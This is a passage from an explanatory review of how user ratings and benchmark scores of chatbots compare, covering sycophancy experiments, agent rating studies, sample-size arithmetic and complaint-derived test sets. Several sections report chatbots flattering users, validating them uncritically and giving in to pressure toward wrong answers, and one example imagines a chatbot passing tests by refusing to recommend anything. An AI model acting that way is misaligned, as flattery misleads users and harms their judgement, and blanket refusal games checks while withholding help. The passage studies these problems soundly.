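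| Trust in the AI's capability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

An evaluator with only the last four rows would conclude that the sycophantic version was better. The first two rows concern the users themselves, and satisfaction surveys would not normally include them. Among participants who wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received the critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one.

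In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the answer less and rated its quality lower, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Bad advice can therefore still influence users who give it a low trust rating.

It is easier to tell whether the sycophantic answers did harm in the imagined disputes than in the real conflicts. The forum's readers had already judged the imagined disputes, so participants who felt more in the right were moving away from that judgement. No outsider judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have been right to feel justified, and an apology isn't always called for.

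The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. A chatbot that calls people's behaviour morally unacceptable is unpleasant to talk to, so the gap in ratings could come as much from disliking condemnation as from liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as approval.

In later experiments, Naveed and Fain (2026) added the missing comparison by testing four versions of GPT-5.4 mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. One had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one put accuracy before agreement but remained respectful. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours,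 and revised them using the chatbot's feedback.

Users rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version, which had no instructions. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. This suggests that people mark a chatbot down for disagreeing with them more than they mark it up for extra flattery. However, the ordinary version was already quite agreeable, and each study had only about 50 people per version, which is often too few to detect differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

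The researchers had also tested each version on questions with known answers, while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants in the two studies did not see these errors, because they were discussing opinions and emails, so their ratings can't show whether people would tolerate a chatbot they had caught giving in to a wrong answer.

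The chatbot's version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails, which another model graded. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which could be good for them on a contested question but may not feel that way. In these everyday tasks, the less popular chatbot was more accurate under pressure but did not leave people measurably better off.

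Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared three versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one, a neutral one whose answers went through a second step to remove approving language, and a challenging one that questioned users' views. In one experiment, 500 people chatted briefly with each version, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose another version to explain that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

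The same researchers ran another experiment on conflicts with others, with 1,099 people. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more than users of the neutral version did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their critical chatbot making people more contrite. The two teams asked different questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

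Sycophancy can also damage people's judgement without complimenting them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were all even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it. This was nearly five times the share among people using an unmodified chatbot, which tended to supply examples that fitted what they already believed. Even if every example was correct, the selection could still mislead users, and they would have no reason to give a thumbs down.

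### Whether better questions would help

One reply to these findings is that users do dislike flattery and will say so if someone asks them openly. The scientist who told Anthropic's interviewer that AI "tends to pander" is an example. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI.

These are opinions about AI in general, and people may not recognise flattery when they receive it themselves. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the chatbot in their own words after talking to it. Those who had the sycophantic version called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who had the critical one. An open question straight after a chat may therefore miss a fault that the same person would complain about in a general interview.

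Another reply is that a thumbs-down remains useful even if a thumbs-up is unreliable. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, although it gives no figures. Claude conversations in which users expressed regret also received low ratings, which supports this. But people were less satisfied with the objective chatbot, which suggests that some users would give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they didn't want to hear. A developer can read the conversation to see who was right before treating the rating as evidence of a fault. Training directly on thumbs-downs without that check could teach a model to avoid disagreement.

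Researchers have had encouraging results with more specific questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal problem with the sycophantic or the neutral version and then rate four kinds of support. The sycophantic version scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for making people feel validated, 0.54 higher for care and understanding, and 0.39 higher for giving them certainty. The two versions did not differ significantly on practical advice and new perspectives. A single question about satisfaction would have combined all of these and probably made the sycophantic version look better in every respect.

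People can also identify sycophancy when the questions describe it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Ratings of highly sycophantic chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations above ratings of less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating from the first group would exceed one from the second about 95% of the time. Excitement scores differed by only 0.46 standard deviations, so a developer who asked only whether the chatbot was too enthusiastic would miss most of the difference. The researchers designed these chatbots to differ greatly in sycophancy, and smaller differences between commercial models would be harder to detect. Users who recognise flattery may also not mind it.

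There is less evidence for delayed questions. In the BITE study, trust tended to fall between the first and second ratings, but only eight people took part. The Claude ratings suggest that a delay helps when users can see the consequences, as with a message they regret sending, but does little when they still hold a false belief.

A different remedy is to ask users the same question repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness, and of how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. A rating from the first day may therefore be a poor guide to later ones, but later ratings are not necessarily more critical of sycophancy.

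Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 people, some of whom had no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot about personal matters where uncritical approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The 12 rounds of ratings did not reveal a problem. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed.

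Users of the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with others. The researchers could detect this difference only because they had a comparison group. A company that offered only the sycophantic version and asked its users the same question would see an average of 5.51, which looks healthy, and neither the company nor the users could tell that it might have been higher.

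## User judgements and benchmark scores compared

Researchers can compare user judgements with benchmark scores by collecting both for the same models. Developers could use whichever was cheaper if the two always agreed, but published correlations range from below zero to 0.97. Much of that variation comes from differences in study design.

### Ratings of software agents

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and repairs software. After each piece of work, the chat window asked the user to rate it from one to five stars. More than 15,000 people used the agent for their own projects in over 36,000 sessions and rated about 5% of those sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent.

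Users rated the agent 5.86% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.83% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Changes to the agent's design affected ratings less. Showing users its plan raised ratings by 3.1%, and making it summarise old parts of a conversation sooner saved money without making users less satisfied.

The difference between the two Claude models is less certain than it looks. Users' ratings alone gave a 95% interval of −3.95% to 11.78%, which includes zero. When the researchers added predicted ratings for the unrated sessions, the interval shrank to between 1.99% and 8.06%, about 39% of its original width. But the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, and predictions that weak can shrink an interval to no less than √(1 − 0.29²), or about 96%, of its width. One possible explanation is that the prediction model was trained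 on some of the same ratings, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. For each type, they calculated how much users' ratings and the benchmark score changed from one model to another. The correlation between these changes was 0.66 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, and −0.18 from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. These correlations show whether ratings rose most on the tasks where benchmark scores rose most, not whether overall satisfaction tracks benchmark scores across many models.

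| Task | Change in user ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build and test failures | +24.05% | +28.87% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.54% | +1.80% |
| Testing code | +4.01% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.62% | −0.75% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.07% | +15.81% |
| Research | −7.84% | +14.62% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

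With only seven data points, neither correlation is reliable. The 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.94 for the first and from −0.82 to 0.66 for the second. The paper reports the second correlation as −0.11 in its text, but calculating it from the rows above gives about +0.30. Some task types had as few as 35 ratings, so the rating changes are also noisy.

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. These included writing code from scratch, one of the most common uses of the agent. Users also sent 32% fewer messages and saved 16% fewer changes to their shared code when working with GPT-5. The lower ratings suggest that they sent fewer messages because they gave up sooner, rather than because GPT-5 needed less help.

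### Studies that found closer agreement

Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, tested models on seven sets of tasks in Estonian. Volunteers then read pairs of unlabelled answers that 12 of the models gave to 57 open-ended questions, and chose the better answer in each pair. The models' win rates correlated at 0.86 with their scores on Estonian school exams and 0.80 with their scores on a test of word meanings, but only 0.48 with grammar correction and 0.44 with news summaries. The score for summaries depends on overlap with the wording of a human-written summary, so a good summary in different words loses points. The volunteers hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they judged the answers as readers rather than users.

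In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), participants held 776 ten-minute conversations, each with one of seven voice assistants, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. Average satisfaction correlated at 0.85 with the average score on 40 benchmark tasks. But GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni both averaged 0.575 on the benchmarks, while users rated them 4.98 and 4.21, a difference of more than four times its standard error.

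Agreement can be just as close for current models. *CineRecon* (2026), a benchmark on reconstructing film clips, ranked 12 models both automatically and by human preference. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.90 for camera consistency, 0.97 for static parts of the scene and 0.83 for moving parts. Both methods ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the top two on all three measures.

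Human and automated scores agreed much less on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated them by the same criteria. These automated judges gave nearly everything top marks. The speakers' scores were lower and, relative to their average, about four times as variable. On individual answers, the speakers' scores correlated with either judge's at only about 0.13.

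The average scores nevertheless put the models in roughly the same order, with Qwen3 first and Llama 3.1 last. This can happen because errors on individual answers largely cancel out when hundreds of scores are averaged. But two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, so the shared order is weak evidence that the judges can replace people. When choosing between pairs of answers, people preferred Qwen3's, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's.

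### Why agreement varies

Correlations are higher when a study includes some very weak models, because those models get low ratings from users and low scores on benchmarks. The published Estonian scores give a correlation of 0.84 between exams and win rates for all 12 models, but 0.54 without the three that people liked least. In the voice assistant study, removing the weakest assistant lowers the correlation from 0.85 to 0.72. Developers usually have to choose between good models, so the lower figures are more relevant to them. Some benchmarks can't separate good models at all. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the leaderboard for SWE-bench, a widely used test of repairing software, can no longer rank its top entries.

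Agreement between user judgements and benchmark scores also depends on how closely the benchmark resembles what people do. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrote programming tasks to look more like real users' requests, which substantially changed agents' scores. Voice benchmarks mostly test correctness, but among dissatisfied users of the voice assistants, 42.8% complained of robotic speech and only 8.7% of poor speech recognition. In that study, Qwen3-Omni used a separate program to produce its speech, which may partly explain why users liked it less than GPT-4o Audio.

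Users may not notice a model's extra ability when their requests are easy. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested models on word, negotiation and navigation games with strict rules. In English, GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 out of 100 and Google's much smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 50.6. But when people brought everyday tasks to the models in ThoughtTrace (Jin and colleagues), they approved of more than 80% of Gemma's replies. No model in that study exceeded 82%, so GPT-5.4, which was also included, was less than two percentage points ahead of Gemma, if at all.

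Users judge chatbots by their own goals, while raters who work from set questions are all judging the same thing. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) used the votes of 115 active Chatbot Arena users to build a separate ranking of models for each person. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04. This low figure probably exaggerates how much tastes differ, because each person's votes cover few of the possible pairs of models, and rankings based on so little data would match poorly even if everyone agreed.

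People can agree with an accurate benchmark only about things they can check. Anyone can see whether an object in a reconstructed film scene is in the wrong place. In the health study, the raters used general knowledge to judge whether an answer seemed trustworthy, so a false but plausible claim could pass. The automated judges had no answer key either, and we can't tell from their low correlation with the raters which group was right.

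Too few votes can also hide real agreement. *SlopBench* (2026) compared an automatic measure of repetitive, formulaic writing with crowd votes on 18 models and found a correlation of −0.115. Agreement would have produced a strong negative correlation. The paper then simulated the voting as if all the models wrote equally well. Fifteen of the 18 real ratings fell within the range that contained 90% of the simulated ratings, so the votes barely distinguished the models. A correlation near zero was therefore likely whether or not the automatic measure was good.

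Users may also be judging a different product from the one the benchmark tested. Evaluators usually run benchmarks through a programming interface (API), while the public uses a chat page with its own instructions and tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared rankings from the two interfaces on nine benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.07 for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to 0.96 for TruthfulQA. If rankings on the same benchmark differ this much between interfaces, evaluators can't expect benchmark rankings to match users' judgements much better.

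### Strengths and limits

| | User judgements | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Whether the chatbot suited a person's purpose, as far as that person can tell | Whether answers to fixed tasks meet a set rule |
| Repeatability | Users, requests and standards change | High if the model and its settings stay the same |
| Cost | Every new version needs new sessions | Mostly computing time once the tasks exist |
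| Leakage into training | Low for new requests | High once the tasks are public |
| Ease of gaming | Flattery and length can raise ratings | Practice on the test items can raise scores |
| Rare harms | Few sessions contain any, and users may miss them | Testers can write as many cases as they need |
| Diagnosing a fault | Interviews give reasons, bare ratings don't | Exact and repeatable, but only for faults someone thought to test |

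Benchmarks are the better choice when the right answer is known but users are unlikely to know it. A test of drug interactions can detect a dangerous error in an answer that patients would thank the chatbot for. Benchmarks can also cover rare situations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that about one in 1,300 of the Claude conversations they studied carried a severe risk of leading the user to false beliefs. At that rate, a random sample of 725 conversations would have a 57% chance of containing none. A tester can write 500 prompts designed to bring out that behaviour and run them on every new version before anyone uses it.

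User judgements are more useful when a product is meant to satisfy people and nobody can list in advance everything that matters to them. Developers of a voice assistant, for example, might not think to test for stilted conversation until users complain about it. Users also make requests that no test set includes, and they react to the whole product, including its speed, manner and handling of misunderstandings. Customers may abandon an agent halfway through a task even if it has a high benchmark score.

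Benchmarks are easier to repeat, although even their results depend on where a model runs. Lillepalu and Alumäe found that the quality of large open models varied widely between the companies hosting them. User judgements can also change because the users do. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. Voters could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters who came back over at least a month, so the arrival of stricter voters can't fully explain the increase.

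Users' ranking of models was much more stable than their satisfaction. In 2024, "both are bad" votes increased, but the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes. People had become harder to please without changing which model they preferred. A developer who compares this year's satisfaction with last year's could therefore wrongly conclude that an unchanged chatbot has got worse.

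The researchers suggest correcting for this by keeping some old models unchanged and having users judge them alongside new ones. Suppose complaints about a chatbot rise from 15% to 21% in six months, while complaints about an unchanged reference model rise from 20% to 26%. The chatbot has probably not got worse. When the researchers estimated the drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

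Benchmarks, like user studies, can be expensive to run. The voice benchmark has about 16,000 items, and running it on 18 models took around 1,520 hours of computing on graphics processors plus $2,400 in fees. The 776 conversations took about 130 hours of participants' time. Gan and colleagues found that scores on 50 well-chosen items correlated at 0.93 with scores on the full benchmark, which makes repeated testing much cheaper. User ratings have no similar shortcut, because collecting a tenth as many makes the standard error about three times as large.

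Developers can inflate scores on either measure, deliberately or not. Public test items can end up in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. User ratings reward whatever pleases people, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings. Hakimov and colleagues recommend their games as a third approach because a program can generate new rounds and check, without an answer key, whether the players reached the goal. Generating new rounds reduces leakage into training data, but a model that is good at describing a word without using forbidden terms may not be good at helping someone plan a trip.

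### How many ratings a comparison needs

Before comparing two chatbots by user ratings, an evaluator should work out how many ratings are enough. For two separate groups of users, the number needed per chatbot is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the chatbots are equal, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

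In CLUE, the average explicit rating has a standard error of 0.02 from up to 1,206 sessions, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.68. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would then require 2 × 2.8² × 0.68² / 0.1², or about 725 sessions for each chatbot. But the published standard error is rounded, and the standard errors for the six individual models suggest a standard deviation nearer 0.8, which raises the requirement to about 1,000 sessions. CLUE had around 200 sessions per model, enough to detect a difference of a little over 0.2 points.

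The evaluator would have to collect more sessions than that, because Liu and colleagues discarded nearly 40% of theirs. Getting 1,000 good sessions for each of two chatbots would take about 3,300 in total. At $6 a session, the final rate in the CLUE study, participants would cost nearly $20,000. If the evaluator needed to detect only differences of 0.2 points or more, twice the original threshold, the number of sessions and the total cost would fall to a quarter.

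Having each person use both chatbots in random order also reduces the number of sessions needed, because it removes some of the variation between generous and strict raters. If people's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 500 people are enough, with 1,000 good sessions in total instead of 2,000. However, the first chat may change what people expect from the second.

Benchmarks need large samples too. Suppose two models take the same test, and on 10% of the questions one model is right and the other is wrong. Detecting a true lead of 2 percentage points then takes about 2,000 questions. A computer can often run them all in an afternoon, but someone has to write them and make sure the answers are correct.

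### Turning complaints into test items

Developers can use interviews to find faults, write test items for those faults, fix the model and then ask users whether they notice the improvement. Several studies have carried out parts of this process.

Hamna and colleagues first interviewed five Indian health organisations, most of which had already deployed chatbots, about what people wanted to know and what made an answer good or bad. They then turned the replies into a list of topics and a set of scoring criteria, and 15 native speakers wrote questions on each topic. One question was whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever, and another was how to control diabetes without taking the tablets. Questions like these rarely appear in medical exams, which many health benchmarks are based on.

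*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the best-documented case of using complaints from a live product. Most of its authors work at the Chinese company Tencent. Its 7,400 test items come from more than 70,000 interactions with a popular Chinese AI assistant, shared with the users' agreement. In 4,900 of the items, a user had disliked the assistant's answer. The model being tested receives the same conversation up to that answer and writes a different one. Another 500 items end with a complaint, and the model has to fix the problem.

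Of the 26 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at replacing disliked answers, with 57.1% of its replacements counted as satisfying, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.2% for GPT-5.5. After a complaint, no model satisfied the user in more than 12.8% of cases. Newer models tended to do better, but the rank correlation between release date and success on the disliked answers was only 0.52.

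A reward model, trained on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked, predicted how users would react to these new answers, which no user saw. In a test on other answers with known reactions, it wrongly marked as good 27.6% of those that users had disliked. At that error rate, a chatbot that gave only bad answers would score about 27.6%, but GPT-5 mini scored 24.0%. The reward model's error rate must therefore be different on the new answers, so the scores don't reliably estimate how many users would be satisfied. In a small check, human experts preferred the answers it had marked as good 83.3% of the time, but these experts were not the users who had complained.

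Gan and colleagues combined the two measures by giving more weight to benchmark items that predict satisfaction. A weighted score from 100 items had a correlation of 0.978 with users' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is too high, because they had also used six of the seven models in each calculation to set the weights. Many different sets of 100 weights could fit seven average ratings equally well, so the weights may not work for a new kind of model.

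None of these three studies went back to users after fixing a fault. The OpenHands experiment on showing the agent's plan is an example of how to do this. The researchers changed the agent, randomly assigned users to the old or new version, and compared their star ratings. A developer could also interview the users.

In the museum example, several users might tell the developer that the chatbot had sent them to places that were closed. The developer could write 200 test items about places whose opening hours had recently changed, and keep half of them from the engineers working on the fix. It should also include places that are open, because a chatbot could pass the other items by refusing to recommend anywhere. Once the new version passes, the developer could randomly assign users to the old or the new one and interview them after their trips, since interviews straight after the chat would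 probably come too early to show the improvement. If 10% of the old version's users report a closed door, the developer would need about 430 interviews per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%.
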